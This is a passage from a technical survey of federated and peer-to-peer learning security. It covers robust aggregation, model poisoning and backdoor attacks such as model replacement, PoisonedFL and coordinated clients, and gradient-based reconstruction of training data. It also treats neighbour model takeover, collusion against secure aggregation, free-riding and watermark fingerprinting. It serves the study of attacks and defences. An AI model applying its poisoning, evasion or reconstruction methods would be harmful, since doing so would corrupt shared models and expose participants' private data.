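These rules work best when honest updates resemble each other, but in federated learning they often don't. If the fifth participant is a hospital with the only patients who have a certain rare disease, its honest update may also be far from the others. The server receives only the numbers, so it can't distinguish an update produced by unusual data from one produced by an attacker. Discarding the update loses the information that the hospital joined to contribute.

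The loss of accuracy varies with the aggregation rule and the task. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' next-word model, replacing the average with a median lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. Shejwalkar and colleagues found smaller losses on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data for every rule except Krum. The average, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding all reached 86.6%, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. The Krum rules are also slow because they compare every pair of updates, which is about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 participants.

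Honest updates vary, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. An attacker can train its model both to contain the backdoor and to stay within the normal range, which weakens the attack somewhat but makes the model more likely to be accepted. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) lists variants of model replacement that use this method to get past checks on the size and spread of updates. Reading the global model helps the attacker because "normal" usually means close to that model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum even made their attack easier. Late in training, Krum tends to select models near the current global model, so it may adopt a nearby backdoored model whole, with no averaging to dilute it.

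### Pushing in the same direction every round

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) present PoisonedFL, an untargeted attack by fake participants that have no real data and never see an honest update. They observed that earlier attacks chose a new direction in each round, so their effects partly cancelled out. For example, the MPAF attack reversed its push on more than 35% of the parameters from one round to the next.

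In PoisonedFL, the attacker randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, and keeps to that choice throughout training. A defence may weaken the push in every round, but what gets through adds up. The attacker compares successive global models to estimate how large honest updates are and to check whether the model is moving in the chosen direction. If it isn't, they push less hard.

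The main experiments had 1,200 genuine participants and 240 fake ones, with a random 10% selected each round. The table gives the share of test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that the model misclassified. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. The Random attack uses random updates, while MPAF has to read the current global model because it pushes that model towards a randomly chosen one.

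| Aggregation rule | No attack | Random | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Norm-bounding | 2.3% | 2.7% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 3.0% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Median | 4.7% | 3.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 75.3% |

Random updates ruin the model as thoroughly as PoisonedFL does under plain averaging, but they do almost nothing against the other four aggregation rules. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the model, because PoisonedFL also keeps its updates in one direction, which requires no reading. However, Xie and colleagues tested versions of PoisonedFL that pushed every parameter equally or used very large updates without adjusting to the global models, and these did less damage than the full attack.

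The results were similar on four other datasets. Across all five datasets and nine aggregation methods, PoisonedFL raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model did little or no better than guessing. The smallest increase was on shopping records with a defence called FLAME, where the error rate rose from 12% to 28%.

One in six participants in these experiments was fake, which is a large share. The attack weakened with fewer fake participants, and Xie and colleagues tested ratios as low as one fake participant for every 100 genuine ones.

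### Coordinated clients and guaranteed votes

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack with a hidden coordinator, a server run by the attacker. Hostile participants first send their updates to this server, which adjusts them together before they go to the real one. The coordinator cannot see honest updates, so it uses the updates its own participants computed before tampering as a guide to what normal ones look like. It also knows which defence the real server uses. On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 92.62% to 9.22% against a defence that examines each participant's past updates.

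Shaaban and colleagues propose a countermeasure that uses each participant's history to estimate what it should be sending and flags those that deviate. The server then estimates what the affected updates would have been and repairs the model instead of retraining it from scratch. They report that accuracy returned to above 90% within a few rounds, using at most a twentieth of the resources needed for retraining. The method requires the server to have access to every participant's individual updates over several rounds, so it does not work with ordinary secure aggregation or with phones that take part only once.

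A different kind of defence gives a guarantee that does not depend on recognising attackers. The server divides the participants into separate groups, trains one model per group, and lets the models vote on each input. A hostile participant can corrupt only its own group's model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the right answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. The majority therefore stays correct with m hostile participants if

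votes for the right answer − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2m

apart from a small correction for ties. With 20 groups and a vote of 14 to 4, the lead is 10, so the answer survives any five hostile participants. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with a large enough lead for a given m. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every parameter of every model.

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) is designed to increase these leads. When participants have very different data, a random division can leave a group with examples of only a few classes, and its model then votes badly on the rest. CARVY-FL estimates what kind of data each participant has from a first update and spreads the kinds across the groups. Nakada and colleagues report that it tolerates nearly twice as many hostile participants as random grouping. However, it calculates the guarantee from leads measured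 with only honest participants present. An attacker who sends a misleading first update might change how the server groups the other participants, and so change those leads.

The number of groups limits the guarantee more severely. To withstand the 240 fake participants in the PoisonedFL experiments, the right answer would need a lead of 480 votes, which requires at least 480 groups. Splitting 1,440 participants into 480 groups would leave three members in each. In Xie and colleagues' tests, an earlier voting method's error rate on MNIST rose from 3% to 88%. This is consistent with the method's guarantee, which covers only a limited number of attackers.

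### How many participants an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include two Google researchers, argue that such experiments are weak evidence about real systems. Published untargeted attacks usually assume only 50 to 100 participants, with the attacker controlling at least 20% of them. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them.

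The attacker would have to buy and root these phones at about $25 each, rent an existing network of hijacked ones, or break into a popular app. They would then need to evade anti-malware checks and pay engineers to keep up with frequent changes to the training software. Anyone capable of this could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might be able to control that many phones, but could probably control the server as well.

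They therefore consider it practical to poison the updates of at most 0.01% of devices. For poisoned data, which doesn't require breaking into the device, they put the limit at 0.1%. Their simulations used between 1,000 and 34,000 participants, with 25 or 50 selected per round. The table gives accuracy with plain averaging on FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records).

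| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data from 0.1% | Poisoned updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(The figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for poisoned updates.)

With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the losses at these shares were at most one point, and they stayed below one point in most settings even with 1% of devices compromised. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, in which 0.1% of devices sent poisoned updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy under norm-bounding fell by less than 5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that simple defences with little overhead are enough. Limiting how much data each participant may contribute also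 made poisoned data largely harmless.

The claim that plain averaging is robust is weaker, because of how the study measures accuracy. It records the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round. But as Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge, a single compromised device can send an update so large that the model learns nothing further. The FEMNIST runs made 50 × 500 = 25,000 selections. If 0.01% of devices are compromised, the chance of selecting at least one is

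1 − 0.9999^25,000 ≈ 92%

In most runs, the recorded accuracy is that of the best model before the attack ruined it. This is a sensible measure for an operator who keeps old versions and would notice the collapse. But the problem returns quickly in larger fleets. With 1,000 devices per round, about one round in eleven would include a compromised device. The case for simple defences still holds, because a cap prevents such updates from having any effect at that scale.

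The experiments also cover only untargeted poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, but that similar mislabelling has no effect as an untargeted attack.

### Fake participants and small groups

Xie and colleagues accept that compromising a large share of real phones is too expensive, but reply that an attacker can create fake ones, for instance by running Android emulators on a laptop. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude this possibility by assumption. They argue that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should first improve its checks on devices. The usual tool for such checks is remote attestation.

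The fake-participant argument is much stronger for small federations than for large ones. Adding 240 fake participants to 1,200 real ones seems feasible for one person with rented computers, if nobody checks enrolment. Matching that ratio in a federation of a billion phones would take 200 million emulators, and even 1% would take ten million.

In cross-silo training, an attacker can control a large share of the participants without creating fake ones, since one hospital in a group of five is already 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues counter that organisations are bound by contract, have professionally maintained systems, and would risk criminal liability. They add that poisoning differs from an ordinary data breach because a thief needs only brief access, while a poisoner has to stay in the system and alter updates for a long time. This is a good reason to discount slow untargeted attacks by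 outsiders, but a weaker one to discount model replacement, which can work in one round, or attacks by a member who harms the shared model to gain a better private one.

The cross-silo experiments tested only poisoned data, which had no effect even with plain averaging. They used 50 silos, where one hostile organisation has a weight of 2%, so the result is weak evidence about a group of five.

Neither side measured how many hostile participants a real system admits. The 0.01% and 0.1% figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, and the ratio of one fake participant to five real ones is an experimental setting. An operator could try to enrol emulators and rooted phones in its own live system and record what share of the places in each round they obtain for a given cost. Researchers could then repeat the attacks, including backdoors, at those shares and report the accuracy of the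 final model as well as the best one. For small groups of institutions, it would be more useful to measure how often attackers break into their servers and gain the ability to change training, even for a single round.

### What an attacker could do blind

On an ordinary device, anyone who can write an update can also read the model, because both require control of the training software. Attackers who cannot read the model are therefore mostly people who tamper only with data. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, querying the app on their own phone doesn't help them, because the app makes predictions with a different model from the one being trained. Such an attacker can train a substitute model and use it to choose the most harmful false labels, but this worked less well when the substitute had a different structure from the real model.

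Attackers can also use the shared model to poison training data. Raj and colleagues describe attacks in which a participant imitates other people's training examples with a GAN, as in Hitaj and colleagues' experiments, and then turns the imitations into poisoned training data. The attacker has to keep reading the global model to do this.

An attacker can, however, scale up the effect of an update it can't read by overstating its number of examples, provided the server accepts that number. If 99 honest participants have 100 examples each and the attacker claims 990,000, it gets about 99% of the weight.

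| Attack | Reading the model | Effect without reading |
|---|---|---|
| False labels in one's own data | Not needed | Small for untargeted attacks, though backdoors are possible |
| Huge random updates | Not needed | Ruins a plain average, but caps and outlier rules stop it |
| Backdoor from poisoned data | Not needed | Needs many participants or an inflated weight |
| Model replacement | Needed to calculate and test the replacement | Only a cruder version, by inflating the weight |
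| Updates that pass for honest ones | Needed to stay close to the current model | Mostly guesswork |
| PoisonedFL | Needed in successive rounds | Can keep its direction but not adjust its strength |
| Undoing adversarial training | Needed to extract an unhardened model | Would need another source for that model |

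## Training without a central server

The standard protocol for peer-to-peer training is decentralized parallel stochastic gradient descent (D-PSGD), which Lian and colleagues proposed in 2017. All participants start from the same parameters, and each has a few neighbours. In every round, a participant:

1. takes a gradient step on a batch of its own data
2. sends the resulting model to its neighbours and receives theirs
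3. averages those models with its own and starts the next round from the result.

Suppose A, B and C from the first worked round form a chain with B in the middle. Training moves their models from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0.2), (0.8, −0.1) and (1.5, 0.2), respectively. Each device then averages its own model and its neighbours' models with equal weights.

| Participant | Models it receives | Parameters after averaging |
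|---|---|---|
| A | B's | (1.0, 0.05) |
| B | A's and C's | (1.167, 0.1) |
| C | B's | (1.15, 0.05) |

The three copies now differ, and nothing from C has reached A yet.

Without a server, A receives B's model by itself. It subtracts the common starting point, (1, 0), to get B's exact update, (−0.2, −0.1), and can then calculate B's only training example as before. Adding a thousand participants elsewhere in the network wouldn't protect B, because A would still receive B's model by itself. With a server, A would receive only the average of all three models and couldn't separate B's update from C's.

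### The case against peer-to-peer privacy

Supporters of peer-to-peer training say it saves bandwidth, lets participants choose their partners, and improves privacy because no single party collects everyone's updates. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) reject the privacy claim in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*. They argue that only one party sees individual updates in a server-based system, while every participant may see them in a peer-to-peer system. They trace the extra leakage to two causes.

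They call the first "local generalisation". In a chain of five participants, the fifth one's update passes through four averages before it reaches the first. The averages combine three, three, three and two models, since each participant counts itself, so the signal shrinks to

1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/54

of its original strength. The second participant's update reaches the first at half strength. Under a server, all five would have a weight of one fifth. A peer's model therefore mostly reflects its own data and its neighbours' data until many rounds of exchange have brought the copies together. In a test on such a chain, the first participant's model had a higher loss on other participants' training data the further away they were.

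The second cause, "system knowledge", is that a participant receives a separate model from each neighbour every round and can compare them. Adding neighbours mixes the models better, which reduces local generalisation, but it also gives an attacker more models to compare. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no network shape protects participants from each other better than an honest server does.

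### What a neighbour can infer

Pasquini and colleagues ran their main experiments on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10, split evenly and at random among the participants. One network was a torus, a grid whose edges join up, in which each of 36 participants had four neighbours. Another copied a real social network of 32 people, with an average of 5.74 neighbours each. The researchers compared peer-to-peer and server-based models at equal levels of overfitting because the two methods learn at different speeds.

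When overfitting was close to zero, the server's global model revealed almost nothing about which images were in the training data, but the peers' models already revealed some of them. This gap closed only when all the peers' models had become nearly identical. In random networks of 36 participants, leakage fell as the number of neighbours rose from 3 to 24. Leakage was worse in larger torus networks of 64 and 128 participants, where each participant still had four neighbours.

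An attacker can make the inference more accurate by averaging the models from its other neighbours, scaling the result suitably, and subtracting it from the victim's model. This leaves a closer estimate of the victim's own contribution. The subtraction helps late in training, when the models are nearly identical and the other neighbours' average approximates everyone else's models well. Early in training, the attack works better on the victim's model as received.

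Reconstructing training images takes more information, because the attacker needs the victim's gradient and must therefore know the parameters the victim started the round with. The attacker knows these parameters in the first round, when everyone starts from the same model, and again once all the copies are the same. In between, it can calculate them if it receives models from all the victim's neighbours. If A in the example also had a link to C, it could calculate B's new starting value for a as (1.2 + 0.8 + 1.5)/3 = 1.167 and subtract that from the next value B sent.

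The attacker can do this without knowing how the network is connected, by trying different combinations of the models it received and seeing which average comes closest to the victim's next model. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed photographs this way from a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, and a curious server would have got the same result.

### Taking over a neighbour's model

A malicious peer with links to all of a victim's neighbours can also choose the victim's parameters. If the victim averages m models, including its own, and the attacker wants the result to be w\*, it sends

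m × w\* − (sum of the other m − 1 models)

To set B's parameter a to 5, A sends 3 × 5 − (0.8 + 1.5) = 12.7, and B calculates (12.7 + 0.8 + 1.5)/3 = 5. Model replacement, described earlier, uses the same arithmetic, but the attacker there couldn't see the other updates and had to wait until they nearly cancelled out. A peer can see them, so the attack works from the first round.

The attacker can do this exactly only if it sends its model last. If the protocol makes everyone send at once, the attacker can use the previous round's models instead. In the test of this version, the attacker still controlled at least 98.7% of the victim's model.

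The attacker can then send the victim parameters that make its next gradient reveal the training images in unusual detail. Pasquini and colleagues used this to reconstruct images from batches of 64 in STL10. The attack takes two rounds, one to set the parameters and one to read the result. An attacker with enough links can run it on many neighbours at once by sending each a different model. The attacker could also plant a backdoor or make the victim's model useless.

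A weaker attack needs fewer links. The attacker estimates the victim's own contribution and sends it back, so that the victim's model fits its own data ever more closely. Pasquini and colleagues found that the targeted model overfitted about ten times as much as the others. (The paper's main text describes the increase as fourfold.)

A value of 12.7 among values near 1 is easy to spot, and a participant can limit how much any neighbour's model changes its own. Limiting this influence makes the takeover harder, but it also gives the participant's own data more weight in its model, which increases the leakage from local generalisation.

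### How far the argument reaches

These experiments involved small, fixed networks of at most 128 participants with similar data. In the server-based version, every participant joined every round. Hospitals might do this but phones do not, so the experiments did not test anything like a fleet of phones. Pasquini and colleagues point out that full participation is the least private form of server-based training, so the choice doesn't favour their conclusion.

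The strongest attacks, gradient recovery in mid-training and the takeover, also require the attacker to be linked to all the victim's neighbours. If 150 participants have five random neighbours each and the attacker is one of the victim's five, the chance that the attacker's other four neighbours are also the victim's other four is about one in 19 million. But an attacker who can choose its links can connect to everyone. Pasquini and colleagues assume attackers can choose their links because peer-to-peer protocols usually allow it and even advertise it. Preventing it would require a party with the power to assign neighbours, and a dishonest one could arrange the network to suit itself.

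In *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024) defend peer-to-peer training. They object that the comparison with centralized training assumes an honest server, although a main reason for removing the server is that no trusted one is available. They measure leakage as mutual information, which is how much an attacker's observations reveal about another participant's gradient, and average it over all honest participants.

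| Arrangement | What the attacker sees | Average leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Server, no secure aggregation | Every gradient | Highest |
| Peers, no secure aggregation | Its neighbours' gradients | Second |
| Peers with secure aggregation | A weighted sum of its neighbours' gradients | Third |
| Server with secure aggregation | The average of all gradients | Lowest |

If every participant is connected to every other, training without a central server leaks as much as training with one, provided that both use secure aggregation or neither does. Image reconstruction experiments with ten participants on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST found the same order of leakage among the four arrangements.

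This ranking supports Pasquini and colleagues more than it seems to. The attacker in the lowest row knows only its own gradient and the overall average, which is all an ordinary participant knows under an honest server, with or without secure aggregation. By Ji and colleagues' own measure, then, a curious participant learns least when there is a server. Their case for peer-to-peer training depends on the top row, where the server is the attacker.

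The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. If each of ten participants has four neighbours, and any of the ten could be curious, a curious participant sees four of the nine other gradients, so the average leakage is 44% of what a server would see. But in that exchange, the four neighbours are completely exposed and the other five participants are not exposed at all.

The second objection from Ji and colleagues is that Pasquini and colleagues relied on a single kind of membership inference. When Ji and colleagues ran two kinds on the same systems, the results disagreed. This weakens the membership comparison but doesn't affect gradient recovery or the takeover, which follow from arithmetic.

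### Networks that keep changing

Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, consider the fixed networks used by both sides unrealistic, because many peer-to-peer systems keep assigning participants new neighbours. They simulated 150 participants (60 for CIFAR-100) on four datasets. In the hardest setting, each participant had only two neighbours, which either stayed the same or kept changing. The table gives the range across the datasets.

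| | Fixed neighbours | Changing neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on the task | 15.8–76.4% | 30.4–80.9% |
| Accuracy of membership inference | 72.0–98.8% | 67.0–94.6% |
| Members found at a 1% false-alarm rate | 2.0–91.8% | 2.0–20.3% |

Changing neighbours improved both accuracy and privacy because information spread faster and each model depended less on its owner's data. Having more neighbours helped in the same way but increased traffic. On CIFAR-10, ten changing neighbours did about as well as 25 fixed ones. Uneven data made leakage much worse, and changing neighbours only partly offset this. Models that overfitted early continued to leak later, even after they handled new data better.

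The tests use a worst-case attacker, which sees every participant's model at regular intervals and sets its threshold using the victim's real training data. Its 94.6% accuracy at membership inference is still concerning, and the study does not include a server-based system for comparison.

It also measures how much each model reveals, but not how many participants receive it. If a participant has two fixed neighbours, only those two ever receive its model directly. If the two were drawn at random in each of 250 rounds, about 97% of the other 149 participants would receive it at least once. A changing network therefore lets any one neighbour infer less about a participant, but exposes that participant to far more possible attackers. An attacker can still recover gradients in such a network if it can see the victim and its neighbours for two consecutive rounds.

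### Adding noise

Without a server, nobody can add the noise needed for differential privacy once to the combined update, so each participant has to add it before sending anything. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and there are 100 participants. If a trusted server adds the noise once to the sum and divides by 100, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.001. If every participant adds its own noise, the standard deviation in the average is 0.1/√100 = 0.01, ten times as much. For a peer that averages only five models, it is about 0.045.

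In *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning*, Biswas, Even and colleagues (2024) tested a noise-based method called Muffliato on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data. A little noise barely reduced membership inference. Doubling the noise made training break down after about 45 rounds, and quadrupling it prevented the model from learning at all.

Touat and colleagues found that changing the neighbours reduces this trade-off. On shopping records, a changing network with an ε of 50 gave better accuracy and less leakage than a fixed one with an ε of 25. Both values are too high to guarantee much privacy, so the evidence for privacy is the measured drop in one attack's success.

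### Sending the model in pieces

Biswas and colleagues propose Shatter, a system in which each participant runs several small relay programs, called virtual nodes, on other machines. The participant splits its trained model at random into as many pieces as it has relays, and each relay passes one piece to other participants' relays. The network of relays changes every round, and the recipients don't know whose piece they have. Every parameter still gets sent, so the group loses no information.

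In the CIFAR-10 tests, 100 participants had very different data. Without protection, the median AUC of membership inference was 88%, where 50% is guessing. Sixteen relays per participant reduced it to 58%. An attacker could then trace 2.5% of received models or pieces to the right participant, down from 36.5%, and average accuracy on the shared task rose from 51.7% to 55.3%. With four or more relays, reconstructed photographs were too blurred to make out. The system sends 2 to 2.5 times as many parameters as D-PSGD.

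Which parameters participants share affects how much an attacker can recover. An attacker could reconstruct recognisable images even when participants sent only the eighth of the parameters that had changed most, but got only blurs from a random eighth. This is because the parameters that change most carry most of the information about the training batch.

Shatter's results assume that all participants have verified identities, follow the protocol and do not pool what they receive. A coordinator also generates the random network, though it doesn't know which relays belong to whom. Each participant still gets a complete working model, so Shatter offers no protection against internal evasion attacks.

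### Secure aggregation among neighbours

With secure aggregation, each peer would learn only the sum of its neighbours' models. This blocks gradient recovery and the takeover, which both require seeing individual models. But Pasquini and colleagues show that two cooperating attackers can still recover a victim's model if their lists of neighbours differ only by the victim, because the difference between their two sums is then the victim's model.

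Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, extend this to attackers whose lists don't differ so neatly. Suppose three colluding peers each receive the sum of a different pair of honest updates to the parameter a:

- A + B = 0.0
- B + C = 0.3
- A + C = 0.7

No two sums differ by just one participant's update, so subtracting one sum from another does not isolate an update. But half of (0.0 + 0.7 − 0.3) is 0.2, which is A's update, and subtracting 0.2 from 0.0 and from 0.7 gives the other two.

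In the attack by Yu and colleagues, the colluders don't know which updates went into which sum, or with what weights, so they also have to work out that pattern. This is a version of the hidden subset sum problem from cryptography. The problem is hard in general, but it is easier here because the same pattern applies to each of a model's many parameters, and sparse networks make the pattern simpler. The colluders find it with lattice reduction, a method for finding short whole-number combinations of given lists of numbers. Yu and colleagues report recovering original updates on image, table and text tasks and using them to reconstruct training data. The colluders follow the protocol throughout, so the other participants would see nothing unusual.

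The attack requires exact sums and enough colluders with different views. In a fully connected network, everyone receives the same sum, so the colluders' views do not differ unless participants drop out midway. But every participant in such a network must handle as much traffic as a server would, plus the cryptography, which removes the main practical reason for avoiding a server.

### Open groups and language models

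A blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and nobody can alter unnoticed, can store the current model in place of the server. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design that divides participants into pools, each run by a coordinator called a miner. Each miner sends its pool the full global model from the latest block, averages the updates it gets back, and submits the result. The network scores all the submitted models on public test data, and the most accurate one becomes the next global model.

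In this design, every miner and participant holds the full model, and each miner has access to the individual updates from its pool, as a central server would. The public test would reject a ruined model, but a backdoored one could still win. García-Márquez and colleagues therefore let the network replace the scoring and averaging rules to suit the expected attacks. They tested the system only on image classification.

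Tests of peer-to-peer training on text have used small models. Biswas and colleagues divided tweets among 50 participants, who fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, to classify tweets as positive or negative. Membership inference reached an AUC of only 56.1% without protection, and Shatter lowered it by three to four points. The researchers think the attack did badly because the model had already learned from other text and so adapted less to each participant's tweets. These results provide little evidence about models that generate text, like the one fine-tuned on court files.

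When volunteers train a large language model together over the internet, fake identities may be a bigger problem than data leakage. If enrolment is open, one person can join under many names, which makes it easier to surround a victim, combine several views of the network or submit poisoned updates. Leakage matters less if the volunteers train on public web pages, because finding out that a page was in the training data reveals little about anyone. Leakage is a greater risk for companies that train on private documents, but they at least know who their partners are. In both cases, under a protocol like D-PSGD, every participant has the complete weights from the first round.

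## Keeping or selling a private copy of the model

A participant can train honestly in every round, save the last global model it receives, and later use or sell that copy. Its updates would not reveal this.

Who loses when a participant keeps or sells a copy depends on where the model's value came from. Many federations fine-tune a language model that one company has already trained at great expense. As Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *EmbTracker*, participants in such projects usually train and exchange only a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of the model fixed. But they need the whole model on their own machines to do the training, so the company has to give every participant its main asset.

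If the federation starts from random parameters instead, the value comes mostly from the participants' data. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) points out that such projects often involve scarce data, which can make the model commercially valuable. A provider may then prefer to sell answers through an online service with a query limit. If one of five hospitals sells its copy, the buyer doesn't need that service, and the other four lose income from a model that their patients' records helped to train. An operator that installs the finished model on every user's phone would lose much less from such a sale.

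Participants can take unfair advantage of the shared model in three ways:

| Behaviour | What the participant sends | Effect on the shared model | Access it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | Honest updates | None | Read |
| Free-riding | Invented updates, with no real training behind them | Slower training, without the data that the participant promised | Read, with write access as cover |
| Selfish sabotage | Harmful updates | Lower accuracy for everyone else | Read and write |

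### Receiving the model without contributing

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the free-rider attack and describes a participant with no data that invents updates to get the final model or other rewards. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022) gives the example of banks that train a loan-evaluation model together. One bank hides that it has contributed no data and receives a model trained on its competitors' records.

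The simplest free-rider returns the parameters exactly as it received them. Suppose a fourth participant, D, joins the first worked round and falsely claims to have one example. The server now divides by five examples instead of four, so the change in the global model shrinks from (0.25, 0.125) to (0.2, 0.1). In general, if free-riders claim a share s of all the examples, the new model is

w_(t+1) = (1 − s) × h_t + s × w_t

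where h_t is the average that the honest participants would have produced on their own. The free-riders slow training down, but they don't change where it ends. Once the honest participants' average equals the current model, the free-riders' contribution equals it too.

Fraboni and colleagues proved a version of this for Federated Averaging, under simplifying assumptions about the loss. They tested it with five honest participants on images and on Shakespeare's plays. When free-riders claimed half the data, the loss fell slightly more slowly, but training still finished on schedule. When they claimed 90%, the loss fell too slowly to reach its minimum in a reasonable number of rounds, although the model's accuracy was about the same.

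A server that sees individual updates can easily catch this free-rider, because its update is exactly zero. A more careful free-rider adds random noise. In the experiments, it matched the noise to the size of the change between the first two versions of the global model, then reduced it over the rounds to mimic the way real updates shrink. The usual defences against poisoning look for abnormal updates, so they are poorly suited to detecting those that stay close to the global model. With secure aggregation, the server can't even see that an update is zero. Researchers are still working on detection for small groups of institutions, as in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026).

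Free-riding makes the most sense in these small groups, where membership is exclusive. A phone user who will receive the finished keyboard model anyway gains nothing by faking an update.

### Making everyone else's model worse

A participant that poisons the shared model ordinarily ends up with the same damaged model as everyone else. *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) studies participants that damage the shared model and keep a better one for themselves. A lender that competes with the other members of its federation might want to do this.

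Each attacker in FedThief trains several models:

1. It keeps a copy that follows the shared model, and uses this copy to compute a harmful update for the server.
2. It trains a private model on its own data. The attackers send each other their gradients for this model, but never send them to the server.
3. It applies its harmful updates to a third copy, which shows what the damage looks like.
4. It learns how to combine the three models' outputs, using some of its own data that it has kept aside for this purpose.
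5. It trains the private model to imitate the combination as well as to fit its own data, and repeats the process in the next round.

The experiments ran for 40 rounds and divided three image collections evenly among 50 participants, 10 or 20 of whom were hostile. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging and Min-Sum, a poisoning method that keeps harmful updates close to honest ones.

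| Hostile participants | Shared model, no attack | Shared model, attacked | Attackers' private data only | Attackers' combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.3% | 54.9% | 49.3% | 57.6% |
| 40% | 61.3% | 38.8% | 50.2% | 56.0% |

When 40% of participants were hostile, the attackers scored 17 points higher than the honest participants but 5 points lower than they would have if everyone had cooperated. Sabotage therefore benefits only a participant that cares more about beating the others than about having a good model.

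The attackers need write access to create their lead, because without an attack everyone has the same model, with 61.3% accuracy. They need read access to benefit from the honest participants' data. Even a damaged shared model contains useful information from the other participants. When Zhang and Ye added the copy of the shared model to the private one, accuracy rose by about 5 points when 20% of participants were hostile and about 3 points when 40% were.

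Aggregation rules that discard outliers did not remove the attackers' advantage. Bulyan, which combines Multi-Krum with a trimmed mean or median, did much worse than plain averaging when 40% of participants used another poisoning method, LIE. The shared model's accuracy fell to 16.2%, while the attackers' model reached 51.6%. When results were averaged over all the rules, honest participants often ended up with a worse model than they could have trained alone.

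The advantage was much smaller on easier tasks. On MNIST it was usually below half a point when 20% of participants were hostile, and in a few cases the attackers' model was slightly worse than the shared one. The attackers also needed 10 or 20 accomplices who pooled their gradients, although one bank in a group of five would have as much data as ten participants with a fiftieth each, and the same weight under plain averaging. The even division of data is a more important limitation, because Zhang and Ye expect the benefit to shrink when the attackers' own data are sparse or unrepresentative.

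### Marking each copy

A watermark is a hidden feature that lets an owner recognise its model. The owner can write a secret string of bits into the parameters, but checking for it requires reading the suspect model's parameters, which someone selling a stolen model through an online service would not allow. The owner can instead plant a harmless backdoor and later test whether the suspect service reacts to its trigger.

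In WAFFLE, an early scheme of this kind, the server puts the same mark in every copy. The mark can show that a model came from the federation, but not who leaked it. To identify the leaker, the server has to put a different mark, known as a fingerprint, in each participant's copy.

Fingerprinting requires each participant's copy to be different, but federated learning normally sends everyone the same parameters. Suppose ten participants with equal weights train the model, and the server raises one parameter by 0.5 in participant A's copy only. If training doesn't change that parameter, averaging the returned copies reduces the mark to 0.05. The server then sends the weakened mark to all ten participants in the next round, so it no longer distinguishes A's copy. Local training can also overwrite a mark.

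Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning*, avoid this mixing by keeping a small part of each model out of the average. Their scheme, TraMark, works as follows:

1. The participants train normally for the first half of the rounds.
2. The server picks out the 1% of parameters closest to zero, which probably matter least to the task, and reserves them for fingerprints.
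3. From then on, the server averages only the other 99%. In the reserved part, each participant keeps its own values.
4. Before sending out each copy, the server trains the reserved part on 100 images that have nothing to do with the task. One participant's copy might learn to put handwritten 3s in the fourth class of a photograph classifier, and another's to put handwritten 7s in the eighth.
5. To trace a leaked model, the server shows it all the digits and finds the one that it most reliably puts in the assigned class.

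The server traced 99.58% of the copies to the right participant in tests with ten participants and four image collections, each divided both evenly and unevenly. Xu and colleagues ran each of the eight settings three times, so this is one failure in 240 copies. Average accuracy on the task fell from 65.44% to 64.90%. FedTracker, an earlier scheme that doesn't confine its marks to a reserved part, traced 50–60% of copies on CIFAR-10.

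The fingerprints survived ordinary attempts to remove them. Pruning 30–70% of the parameters, by setting the smallest ones to zero, left both accuracy and tracing largely intact, while heavier pruning damaged both. Thirty more passes of training on a participant's own data also made little difference, unless the learning rate was high enough to harm the model.

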